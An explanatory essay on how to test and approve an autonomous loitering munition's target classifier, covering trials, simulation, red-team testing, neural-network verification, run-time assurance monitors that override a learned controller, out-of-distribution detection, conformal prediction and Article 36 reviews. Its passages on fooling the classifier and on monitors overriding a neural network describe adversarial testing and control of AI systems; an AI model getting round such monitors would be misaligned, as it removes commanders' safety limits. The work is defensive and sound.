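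The bomb's operational trial lasted from June 2018 to May 2019. According to DOT&E, F-15E aircraft released 59 bombs, 43 of them in the normal attack mode, and a scoring board ruled that three of the releases didn't count as tests. Even if all 43 normal attacks had been valid and successful, they would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below 6.7%. At 59 releases a year, the 35,880 trials for the munition would take about 600 years.

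In fiscal year 2021, the US Navy flew four missions with the bomb on a different aircraft, the F/A-18E/F, and DOT&E reported that all four were unsuccessful. Even at a 35% failure rate, the top of the earlier range, four failures in a row would happen only about 1.5% of the time, so the earlier results probably did not apply to the new aircraft. DOT&E later described trouble using the bomb's network functions on that aircraft and a hardware problem during ejection, neither of which involved distinguishing tracked from wheeled vehicles. The bomb performed as expected in two tests in fiscal 2024, after engineers had resolved many of the difficulties. A weapon's tested conditions therefore have to include the aircraft that carries it and the crew that operates it.

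Much of the evidence is not public. DOT&E put its evaluation of the F-15E trial in a classified report. On 30 July 2026 the office also removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO, an American government watchdog, although the files were still online in mid-August for anyone who knew their addresses. The office may have fewer results to publish in future. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in 2025 the defence secretary ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30.

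Militaries have a good reason for some of this secrecy, since a list of the conditions in which a weapon fails would help an enemy defeat it. But secrecy also means outsiders often can't check a government's claim that a weapon is predictable.

### Simulated flights

A simulator can fly the munition over thousands of valleys without expending any munitions or endangering anyone. The Department of Defense points out that some autonomy software runs no faster than real time. In that case, 35,880 half-hour flights would take about two years on one computer, or about a week on 100. The department recommends running the weapon's actual software in the simulator where possible, instead of an approximation.

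The guidebook also states that simulation should complement live tests, not replace them. More simulated flights make an estimate more precise, but they don't correct errors in the simulator. If the simulated snow is smoother than real snow, a million flights will give a precise failure rate for the simulated snow, but the rate for real snow may be different.

The US Navy tests some warship defences, which are among the oldest autonomous weapons, on a remotely controlled ship with real radars and weapons, because firing missiles at a crewed ship would be too dangerous. DOT&E (2015) reported that simulations had been useful but had failed to reproduce the results of many of these tests. Scenes on land, such as a harvester among farm buildings, are probably harder to simulate than a missile approaching over open water.

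Simulators have improved since then, and some trials are possible only in simulation. According to DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report*, the final 42% of the required mission trials for the F-35 fighter took place in a simulator that could generate newer enemy systems, in greater numbers, than the test ranges could. Testers first thoroughly *validated* the simulator, which means they checked that it represented reality well enough for its purpose. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* says there is a "critical need" to validate simulations against live data, and that realistic operational tests routinely reveal new ways for systems to fail.

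To validate the munition's simulator, testers could film a real road, recreate it in the simulator and compare the classifier's scores. They need to compare the spread of the scores as well as the average. Suppose civilian vehicles score 0.60 on average both in the simulator and on the real road, and the munition dives at anything above 0.90. The scores follow a bell curve in both cases, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in the simulator and 0.12 on the road. The simulator then predicts that the munition will dive at one civilian vehicle in 11,000, but the real rate is one in 160, about 70 times higher.

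Live trials can catch an error like that because every vehicle provides a score. They are much worse at directly confirming a very low failure rate. If the simulator predicts that 0.2% of launches will fail and 60 live launches produce no failures, the result is consistent with the prediction, but also with any failure rate up to about 4.9%.

### Letting an opponent choose the test

Random trials are a poor way to find the rare weaknesses that an enemy with a captured munition would search for. If one scene in 10,000 fools the classifier, 299 random trials have only a 3% chance of including such a scene.

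The Department of Defense recommends *adversarial testing*, in which testers called a red team play the enemy and try to make the system fail. It warns that the team's assumptions about an enemy may be wrong. If the team fools a munition on 30 of 40 attempts, that doesn't mean the munition would fail 75% of the time in ordinary use. A team that finds no failures in two weeks has shown only that those people couldn't find one in that time with the tools they had.

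The effort the team needed to fool the munition is more informative than how often it succeeded. It is much worse if someone with a laptop can fool the munition in a day than if a team needs six months and a copy of the software. Testers should give the team at least what a real enemy could obtain, which probably includes a captured munition. They should also keep some of the team's methods from the developers. Otherwise, the developers may train the classifier against those particular tricks and learn little about how it performs against others.

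Experts can find some dangers without running a trial. The guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the mandatory safety processes but before the flight tests, a team worked through how a wrong, missing or badly timed command could cause harm. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for handing control between the human and the software. The findings led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures.

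Even a long list of dangers may be incomplete, and it doesn't give the probability of any of them. Engineers can sometimes prove that a component will never do a certain thing, or add a separate mechanism to prevent it, but neither method is a form of testing.

### Testing again after a change

When a test reveals a fault in ordinary software, a programmer can often find the faulty line and correct it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* argues that developers can't repair a neural network this way, because they don't know where in the network the error arose. They have to retrain it, which can change its behaviour in other ways. The earlier tests count as evidence about the new version only if someone can show that the two versions behave alike.

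An easy first check is to run both versions on the images recorded in earlier trials and compare their results image by image. If each makes 50 mistakes on 10,000 images, their error rates are identical, but all 50 of the new version's mistakes could be on images the old one got right. This check works well for a classifier that only labels images, but is less useful for software that steers, because the new version might have flown somewhere else and recorded different images.

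Repeated testing can also let a bad munition through. A munition with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test. If the developers retrain it without improving it and submit 20 versions, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass. An official who sees only the successful test would think the evidence much stronger than it is. Developers should therefore have to report every attempt. They also need fresh test images, because a model repeatedly adjusted to suit the old ones may do well only on those.

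Not every change to a system requires another 35,880 trials. A new font on the operator's screen doesn't affect the classifier's input, but a new camera lens might affect it in every kind of weather. The developers need to explain which earlier results a change could have affected and repeat those tests.

It may be unclear when to retest a system that learns while in use. The Department of Defense calls test results for such a system a "snapshot". Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable until the vehicle has to cross a ploughed field. Richard and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with AI agents that keep a memory between tasks. Such an agent can behave differently than it did in last month's tests, even if nobody has updated the software, because its memory has grown. They propose giving test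 evidence an expiry condition and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

They also expect some of the evidence to come from systems already in service. The Department of Defense similarly recommends monitoring systems continuously after they enter service, because many of the most serious failures are too rare to appear in trials. But a launch provides evidence only if somebody finds out what the munition hit, which can be difficult behind enemy lines. If an army launches 1,000 munitions, checks 100 of the strikes and finds no mistakes, the results support a failure rate below 3%, not 0.3%. Even the 3% figure assumes that the strikes it could check were typical of the rest.

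## Can behaviour be proved or bounded instead of sampled?

Trials only sample a weapon's behaviour, so they can miss failures in untested cases. Two engineering methods partly address this problem. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that software never does a certain thing for any input in a chosen set. *Run-time assurance* leaves the software unchanged and adds a simpler mechanism that overrides it near a set limit. Both can give much firmer guarantees than trials can about where a munition flies and for how long, but they help far less with determining whether the object in its camera's view is a tank.

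### A proof about one neuron

A neural network consists of many units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, then adds up the results and a constant. In many networks, the neuron then applies a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which replaces any negative total with zero.

Suppose a toy classifier has one neuron and two inputs, an object's warmth *w* and length *l*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is

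max(0, 2*w* + *l* − 1.2),

and the munition dives at any score above 0.9. The developers want to prove that it never dives on an object with a warmth of at most 0.5 and a length of at most 0.8. Infinitely many combinations fit that description, but there are only two cases to check. If 2*w* + *l* − 1.2 is negative, the score is 0 and the munition doesn't dive. Otherwise the score equals 2*w* + *l* − 1.2, which is greatest when both inputs are at their upper limits: 2 × 0.5 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. This is below 0.9, so the property holds for the whole set.

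If the developers raise the warmth limit to 0.7, the highest score becomes 1.0 and the property fails. The calculation also gives a *counterexample*, an object with *w* = 0.7 and *l* = 0.8 on which the munition would dive. Only about 0.45% of the larger set would cause a dive, so 299 trials chosen uniformly at random from it would have a 26% chance of producing no dive.

Larger networks are harder to verify because each ReLU can be on or off, which gives up to 2^*n* cases for *n* neurons. A quick alternative is to find the greatest value of each neuron separately and add them up, but this can overestimate the score. For example, if the score is max(0, *w* − *l*) + max(0, *l* − *w*), each neuron can reach 1, so this method gives a maximum of 2. But the two neurons are never on together, so the true maximum is 1. A tool can calculate the true maximum by treating *w* > *l* and *l* > *w* as separate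 cases. The best current tools use quick bounds and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

### From days to minutes

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with 45 neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that even that many simulations can't prove that a network never gives bad advice between the simulated points.

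Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, which gave up to about 2 × 10^90 cases. Katz and colleagues avoided most of these by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Their tool searched for an input that would violate the property. During the search, it could temporarily break the ReLU rule and repair the violation later. It split a neuron into cases only when several repairs had failed to resolve the violation. The problem is *NP-complete*, which in practice means that no known method is fast in every case.

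The tool proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It proved another property for 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input on which one network's advice disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to fix this by retraining.

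The checks also exposed a mistake in one of the properties. The team had expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The tool found violations in 35 networks, but these turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly favoured repeating their previous advice. A formal proof shows that software meets its specification, but people still have to decide whether the specification is right.

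The tools have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest in which each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, each within the limit of 116 seconds. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That percentage depends on which questions the participants proposed and voted for, so it isn't the chance that the tool would settle a question about a weapon. α,β-CROWN settled 63% of 60 questions about image classifiers, many of which were chosen for their difficulty.

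The classifiers behind those 60 questions also show that a provable claim can be much weaker than a test score. One of them correctly labelled 83.5% of small test photographs in ten categories. But α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of them that the label was correct and would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. When the developers trained the same kind of network to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, it labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the provable share fell to 35.5%.

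Verification tools have bugs too. The contest organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. They recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Because of rounding, a network's output very close to a threshold can also depend on the software and hardware that run it. One long-term goal of the contest is to require tools to write out their proofs. A weapon's developers would want an independent program to check such a proof, and the proof should apply to the model as it runs on the munition's own processor.

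### "Never select a civilian vehicle"

ACAS Xu is a good subject for proofs because its inputs have a clear meaning. An engineer can describe "another aircraft close by and directly ahead" as a range of distances and angles. The munition's classifier receives only the colour of each pixel in an image. To prove that it never selects a civilian vehicle, which is the property that matters most to a commander, the developers would first have to specify exactly which images show one. Nobody knows how to write that specification, and if somebody did, they could use it to recognise civilian vehicles and wouldn't need a learned classifier.

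They can instead take a photograph that a person has labelled as a harvester, and prove that no change of up to 2 steps in any colour value would make the classifier call it armour. This is useful because it rules out one kind of deliberate tampering and some kinds of camera noise. But snow on the harvester's roof, or a view from the other side, changes many pixels by far more than 2 steps, so the proof does not cover either case. One set of questions in the contest concerned camera movements, some of only a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a munition flying at 30 metres per second covers in a third of a microsecond.

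A more ambitious approach is to use a second neural network to describe the images. In one set of questions from Ladner and colleagues, a generator draws a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, while four other numbers vary the surroundings. The tool then checks whether another network estimates the right distance for every image the generator can draw within given limits. A developer might similarly train a generator to draw harvesters in all kinds of light and weather, then try to prove that the classifier never mistakes any of them for armour. This would be far better than testing a few thousand photographs. But the proof would cover only the harvesters the generator can draw, which would exclude one under a camouflage net if the generator had never learned to draw it. The developers would have to validate the generator against real scenes, as they would a simulator.

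A specification written in terms of pixels can't include facts that the camera doesn't record, such as whether a covered truck seen from above is carrying soldiers or vegetables.

### A simple controller that can take over

Run-time assurance starts from the assumption that engineers may never be able to prove enough about a complex controller, so they build a safe system around it. A basic version works as follows:

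1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor measures the aircraft's position, speed and heading, and predicts what would happen if a simple backup controller took over now.
3. If the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits, the proposed command goes through.
4. If the margin has almost run out, the backup takes over until the aircraft is safe again.

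The F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system works this way. When it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Engineers don't need to know why the pilot was flying at the ground, and the same design would work if a neural network were flying. They need to trust only the monitor, the backup controller and the switching rule, all of which can be simple enough to analyse.

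Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give an exact version of the monitor's prediction. Let *x* be the aircraft's current state, and let *φ*(*t*, *x*) be its state after *t* seconds under the backup. The engineers choose a function *h* that is zero or more whenever the aircraft is within its limits. They also choose a second function, *h*_b, that is zero or more only in a smaller set of states, such as level flight well inside the boundary, which the backup can maintain indefinitely. The safety margin, for a prediction that looks *T* seconds ahead, is the smaller of

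*h*_b(*φ*(*T*, *x*)) and the lowest value of *h*(*φ*(*t*, *x*)) for *t* from 0 to *T*.

The first quantity shows whether the backup would bring the aircraft to a lasting safe state in time, and the second shows whether the aircraft would break a limit on the way there. As long as the margin is at least zero, the backup can still bring the aircraft to safety.

For example, suppose the munition flies straight towards the edge of its area at 30 metres per second, and the backup is a hard turn with a radius of 90 metres. The turn takes 90 metres, a half-second delay before it begins takes another 15, and the engineers allow 20 metres for errors in the measured position. The monitor must therefore start the turn at least 125 metres from the edge. The mathematics is correct, but the model of the aircraft assumes still air. With a wind of 10 metres per second behind the munition, the delay and the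 turn together would take about 160 metres, so the munition would cross the edge even if its measured position were exactly right.

A sudden switch to the backup can disrupt a flight that needs to go close to a limit. Singletary and colleagues' system, called Guardrails, instead blends the pilot's commands with the backup's. As the margin shrinks, the blend shifts smoothly from full control by the pilot to full control by the backup. They tested Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. In all 14 test scenarios, over five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, acceleration and where it could fly, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

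The Guardrails flights tested the system with a human pilot, not with an AI agent in command. AI agents can also fly the X-62A, and *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the US research agency DARPA has used the aircraft in a programme on AI in air combat. A human who is trying to break the limits is a demanding test, but a neural network might issue rapid or erratic commands that no pilot would. By themselves, 14 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 19%. Most of the case for Guardrails comes from the mathematics, so the flights are mainly useful as evidence that the model of the aircraft is accurate enough.

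*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulated test with a neural network in command that had learned to fly by trial and error. The researchers designed the safety system with a simpler model of an aircraft, then tested it on a detailed model of the X-62A. After they tuned its parameters, it prevented collisions and kept the aircraft out of forbidden areas. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a planned flight test of another neural network controller. The test also has a human safety pilot ready to take over at any time and extra space between the aircraft, so the planners evidently did not want to rely on run-time assurance alone.

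### Which limits can a monitor enforce?

A monitor can enforce a limit only if it can measure how close the munition is to breaking it, and if the backup still has time to act.

| Limit | What the monitor needs | How enforcement could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay inside the area | Position, speed and wind | An enemy falsifies the navigation signal |
| Disarm after 30 minutes | A clock | The disarming mechanism breaks |
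| Stay below a set speed | A speed sensor | The sensor gives a false reading |
| Never dive within 300 metres of a house | Position and a map of houses | The map is out of date |
| Never dive on a civilian vehicle | A dependable way to recognise one | The monitor makes the same mistake as the classifier |

The first three limits concern place, time and speed, which engineers know how to measure. They can estimate how often each sensor fails and add a backup. The limit on houses partly substitutes for recognising civilians, because it keeps the munition away from places where they are likely to be. It does not protect civilians who are away from houses, such as a family in a car on the valley road.

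Identification is different because the monitor has nothing simple to measure that would show when to switch to the backup. The backup itself is easy, since the munition can keep circling. A second classifier could act as the monitor, but it might share the first one's weaknesses. The monitor must also trigger the backup early enough. If the munition needs 60 metres of height to pull out of a dive, detecting a school bus at 50 metres is too late.

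The monitor can guarantee, within the accuracy of its sensors and model, that any mistaken strike will happen inside the area and time limit the commander chose, but it does not lower the classifier's error rate.

### Noticing an unfamiliar object

A monitor might still be able to detect when an image is unlike the classifier's training data, and block a dive. A typical *out-of-distribution detector* scores how unfamiliar each image looks and flags those that score above a threshold. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes two kinds of error, flagging a familiar image and missing an unfamiliar one. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

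Researchers usually fix one kind of error at 5% and report the rate of the other as FPR95, but they differ on which error they fix. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that learn by trial and error, the detector catches 95% of anomalies, and FPR95 is the share of normal cases it wrongly flags. Under both definitions, FPR95 is 0% for a perfect detector and about 95% for a useless one.

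Established detectors are far from perfect. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports average FPR95 scores of 31.7% for ViM, 34.3% for OpenMax and 63.8% for ODIN on a standard benchmark of small photographs. Depending on the definition, ViM either misses about a third of unfamiliar images or raises a false alarm on about a third of familiar ones. It did much better when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits (18%) than when they were photographs from a similar collection with different categories (49%), which is closer to the problem of detecting a harvester among armoured vehicles.

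For a weapon, a 5% error rate may be too high even for the better-controlled kind of error. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduced a dataset of 3.1 million images that allows a stricter comparison at 1%. At that level, the other error rate was above 30% for most methods, even on categories of unfamiliar images that were supposed to be easy. The paper concludes that reliable detection is still an unsolved problem.

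An imperfect detector could still prevent some bad strikes. Suppose 100 harvesters of an unfamiliar type pass through the valley, and the classifier classifies 40 as armour. If the detector misses 32% of the harvesters, and its misses are independent of the classifier's mistakes, the munition would attack about 13 instead of 40. But both systems will probably err on the harvesters that look most like tanks. In the worst case, all 32 harvesters that the detector misses are among the 40, and it prevents only eight strikes.

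Detecting unfamiliar inputs also faces a theoretical obstacle. The best possible score compares how likely an image is among unfamiliar inputs with how likely it is among familiar ones. Developers can estimate the second likelihood from their training data, but to estimate the first they need examples of the unfamiliar inputs the munition will meet, and in a war the enemy chooses some of those inputs.

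### A set of labels with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* is a way to attach a guarantee to a classifier's uncertainty. Instead of giving each image one label, the classifier gives it a set, such as "armour" alone, or "armour or harvester" when it can't rule either out. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α, and the method guarantees that

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α.

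In the common version, *split conformal prediction*, the developer sets aside labelled images that the classifier did not train on. Suppose there are 199 of these calibration images and α is 5%. For each one, the developer calculates how badly the classifier's output fits the true label, then sorts the results from best to worst. The 190th result becomes the threshold. The set for a new image includes every label that fits no worse than the threshold.

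If the new image comes from the same source as the 199 others, the fit of its true label is equally likely to have any rank, from best to worst, among all 200. The set includes the true label if it ranks in the first 190, and the chance of that is at least 190/200, or 95%. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how good it is, though a bad classifier produces larger sets.

The munition could use these sets by diving only when the set contains "armour" and nothing else. More than 5% of its dives could still be mistakes, because the guarantee applies to the average over all vehicles rather than to the ones it dives on. Out of 1,000 vehicles, about 50 may have sets that leave out the true label. If the munition dives on 100 vehicles and those 50 are all among them, half of its dives are mistakes.

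Developers can get a more useful guarantee by calibrating on civilian vehicles separately. The chance that a civilian vehicle's set leaves out its true label is then at most α, and so is the chance that the munition dives on it. For an α of one in a thousand, they need at least 999 labelled images of civilian vehicles. With fewer, the method must include every label every time, so the munition never dives.

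All of this depends on an assumption called *exchangeability*. Roughly, the calibration images and the new image must be like draws from the same shuffled pack, so their order carries no information. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of this assumption "all too common" and warns that the resulting sets can be misleading. A military violates the assumption when it moves the munition to a new theatre, where the terrain, the vehicles and the enemy's camouflage are different.

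Even a change in the mixture of familiar scenes can make the sets less reliable. According to *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), they miss the true label too often when difficult cases are more common in use than in calibration. Suppose five sixths of the calibration images show open country, where the sets contain the true label 99% of the time, and the rest show towns, where they do so 75% of the time. The average is the promised 95%. If the army then fights in a region where half of the scenes are in towns, the average falls to 87%, but the munition still reports its sets in the same way.

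*C-GRPO* (2026), a paper about training language models, includes a bound on how much coverage can be lost when the data change. The loss is at most the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two sources of data. In the example, this distance is one third if town and country scenes never look alike, so the bound guarantees only about 62% coverage, although the true figure is 87%. Coverage in the paper's experiments was also higher than the bound guaranteed. But a commander needs to know the distance to use the bound, and she can't measure it until she has data from the new theatre.

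The loss can also be severe. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines such predictions after COVID-19 changed the data, and describes the failures on some tasks as "catastrophic". On those tasks, the fit scores had shifted by 0.68 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap).

An army could send a reconnaissance drone to film the new valley first, but somebody would still have to label the vehicles. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) studies a method that doesn't need those labels. The classifier labels the new images itself, partly at random where it is uncertain, and the method recalibrates on the results. In experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, this recovered some of the lost coverage but made the prediction sets larger. The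 munition's sets would then include "harvester" alongside "armour" more often, so it would dive less often and let more real tanks pass.

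## What do weapons reviews and approval rules ask about predictability?

Before an army can issue the loitering munition to its troops, somebody has to decide whether the evidence about it is good enough. For most states, this decision involves a legal duty under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds the state. A state that buys the munition abroad must therefore review it too.

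The treaty leaves almost everything else to each state. It sets no procedure or standard of evidence, and it doesn't require states to publish the results. It also binds only the states that have joined the Protocol, which number more than 170 but don't include the United States, Israel or India. Lawyers disagree about whether customary international law imposes the same duty on those outside it. A state outside the Protocol still has a practical reason to review its weapons, because some weapons are illegal for every state and it needs to know whether it is about to buy one.

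The United States conducts reviews under its own policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires the armed services to carry out a legal review whenever they intend to acquire or modify an autonomous weapon. It explicitly covers modified weapons, while the treaty mentions only new ones.

A review under Article 36 consists largely of prediction, although the article doesn't use the word "predictability". The reviewer has to judge what would happen if troops used a weapon that may never have been tried in war.

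### Taking the munition through a review

William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, explains in a Lieber Institute article on unexplainable AI that a review normally starts with the weapon's *intended use*. The reviewer need only consider the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. If the intended use changes, the state needs further legal advice.

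The rule keeps reviews manageable, since almost any weapon would be unlawful in some imaginable use. But it makes the result depend on a description that probably comes from the people who want the weapon. "Attack armoured vehicles in open country, in daylight, for up to 30 minutes" gives the reviewer a forecast that testers can check. "Attack enemy vehicles" would include pickup trucks in a town at night, and no realistic set of trials could support a forecast that broad. Boothby adds that tests of AI have to reproduce the kind of data the system will receive and the tasks it will be given. For the munition, this means images from its own camera, taken at its flying height and speed.

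The reviewer also checks whether international law bans this type of weapon outright, as it bans poison gas and lasers designed to blind people. An ordinary explosive warhead passes easily, but if the developers saved battery power by letting the munition land beside the road and wait for a vehicle, it might count as a mine and fall under special rules. The rules on mines include a numerical reliability limit, which is rare in a treaty. Under a 1996 protocol, no more than one in a thousand remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may still work as a mine after 120 days. That limit applies to a mechanism that switches the mine off, which engineers know how to test. No treaty sets a comparable limit on how often a weapon may misidentify a target, for example by mistaking a harvester for a tank.

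A harder question is whether the weapon is *indiscriminate by nature*, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. A rifle passes this test because a soldier can aim it at the enemy, even though he can also fire it at civilians. With the munition, the commander chooses only a place and a time. She can direct it at military objectives only if she can foresee that whatever it strikes there will be one, so for an autonomous weapon this test is largely a test of predictability. A munition that dived on vehicles at random would fail in a valley with civilian traffic, though it might pass for use over a desert where the only vehicles were tanks. The law sets no error rate above which a weapon counts as indiscriminate.

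Proportionality and precautions depend on the circumstances of each attack, so the reviewer can't settle them in advance. But the reviewer can ask whether a commander would have what she needs to judge them, such as the blast radius, the conditions in which the classifier often errs, and a way to learn how much traffic is in the area of the attack.

### Evidence that a lawyer has to judge

Weapons reviewers are usually lawyers, but much of the evidence about an autonomous weapon is statistical, and a true statistic can easily mislead a reviewer who doesn't know what else to ask.

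Suppose the munition's test report states that the classifier mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for armour and recognises 90% of armoured vehicles. Both figures sound reassuring. But the commander needs to know what share of strikes will hit civilian vehicles, and this depends on the traffic. If *r* civilian vehicles pass for each armoured one and the munition dives on the first match, the share is

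0.001*r* / (0.001*r* + 0.9).

About 1.1% of strikes hit a civilian vehicle when there are ten civilian vehicles for each armoured one, and about 36% do when there are 500. The classifier and the test report are the same in both cases, so a reviewer who didn't ask about *r* might approve the munition for both.

Boothby expects testers to work closely with developers and to give the reviewing lawyer an evaluation, or even a measurement, of how far people can trust the system. This would give the lawyer some expert help, but the testers may come to share the developers' blind spots. Boothby also argues that testers must have a complete list of the things that can make an AI system perform badly, including bias, hacking and corrupted software, and must test for all of them. Nobody can write a complete list for a learned classifier, but the lawyer can at least ask which conditions the testers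 left out and how hard anyone has looked for others.

Boothby also wants testers to check that the system reliably alerts its operator when it isn't operating as designed. A munition without a radio link can't send an alert, so it would have to disarm itself instead. He points out that an AI system can also do its task incorrectly while operating as designed. A classifier can mistake a harvester for a tank without malfunctioning, in which case the operator would get no alert.

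The reviewer also has to decide how much of the system to examine. *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article on opaque AI and the law of armed conflict, warns against looking only at the software that selects targets. Navigation software can also influence what a weapon hits, and the same perception software may be used for both navigation and target selection. For example, a Russian drone on its way to a petrol station struck an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia, killing three people. A review limited to how well the drone recognised propane tanks would have missed the cause of those deaths.

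### The conditions a reviewer might set

A reviewer doesn't have to approve or reject the munition for every use. According to Boothby, commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful, subject to any limits in the review or in the documents that explain how to use the weapon. If the reviewer learns that the classifier fails in snow but leaves this out of those documents, the commander may never find out. An approval for the munition might therefore include these conditions:

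1. Attack only tanks and armoured personnel carriers of the types used in the trials.
2. Launch only over open country, in daylight, without snow or fog.
3. Limit each flight to 20 square kilometres and 30 minutes, after which the munition disarms itself.
4. Launch only if reconnaissance from the past 15 minutes shows no more than nine civilian vehicles for each armoured one.
5. Block any dive within 300 metres of a house, using a map that the army has checked that month.
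6. Install only the software version that the testers examined, with no learning during use.
7. Don't let munitions share detections until testers have flown them together.
8. Investigate every mistaken strike, and suspend the munition after the fourth in the first 100 launches whose results the army can check.

With the invented error rates above, the limit on traffic keeps mistaken strikes just under 1% of all strikes. In the valley where 100 civilian vehicles come into the camera's view, the commander could launch only if she expected at least 12 armoured ones. If she had no recent reconnaissance, she couldn't launch.

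The number of mistaken strikes that triggers a suspension is a compromise between catching bad munitions and keeping acceptable ones in use. Suspending a munition after four mistaken strikes in 100 launches would ground one with a true rate of 1%, which meets the standard, only about 2% of the time. It would ground one with a true rate of 5% about 74% of the time. Suspending after the first mistaken strike would catch almost every munition with the 5% rate, but it would also ground an acceptable one about 63% of the time. A reviewer could reasonably choose the stricter rule anyway, since each mistaken strike may kill somebody.

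The munition's software can enforce the limits on area and time, but the limits on weather and traffic depend on a commander who may be under attack and eager to launch. The reviewer should therefore also look at how the army trains its commanders and whether they can get reconnaissance that is only 15 minutes old.

### Approving software that nobody can explain

Boothby asks whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how the system turns its data into an answer. He worries that it may reach the right answers for the wrong reasons, then apply the same reasoning later with disastrous results. For example, a classifier that has learned to label anything large on tracks as armour would mislabel a tracked harvester.

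*Algorithmic fog of war* takes the firmer view that AI that isn't interpretable to any degree is inconsistent with states' legal obligations, because much of the law of armed conflict relies on people being able to foresee what will happen. According to the article, armies still want such software because learned models outperform hand-written rules in cluttered, changing environments. Autonomous weapons are most useful where an enemy jams communications or events move too fast for people, and these environments are often cluttered and changing. Armies therefore have the strongest reasons to use opaque software where its effects are hardest to foresee.

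Boothby leaves the legal question open, but he expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree. They might set thresholds in national policy, with higher ones for uses in which a mistake would be worse, and testers would measure each system against the threshold for its use. He suggests that a system that helps decide whether to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten on a scale from zero to ten. He also doubts that a state fighting for its survival would give up a useful weapon because nobody could explain it. He may well be right, but that doesn't settle whether the law allows the state to use it.

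Thresholds would help reviewers, who now have to decide for themselves how predictable a weapon must be. But no finite number of trials could establish a score of ten, and each score would have to be given for specific conditions, since the same munition might score eight over open country and two in a town.

If a weapon's workings are completely opaque, it seems better to narrow its approval than to refuse it automatically. For example, if all the good results come from summer trials and testers can't tell what the classifier relies on, the reviewer can approve the weapon for summer only. This approach fails when an enemy can change the conditions during battle, because the commander may not notice that they are no longer the approved ones.

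### When the weapon is no longer the one that passed

If the army retrains the munition's classifier a year after approval, the approval rests on tests of software the munition no longer uses. The treaty doesn't define how large a change makes a weapon "new". A new warhead probably does, but retraining is harder to classify because the munition looks the same afterwards.

One solution is to keep reviewing a weapon throughout its service life. The best argument for this is the purpose of Article 36. States agreed to find out whether their weapons would be unlawful, and they can't do that by relying on a review of last year's software. The objection is that the article requires a decision when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, and a duty of permanent monitoring goes beyond the text. Frequent reviews could also become a formality. A lawyer who has to approve updates every week will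 probably sign most of them without learning much, and commanders may mistake each signature for a judgement about their own attack.

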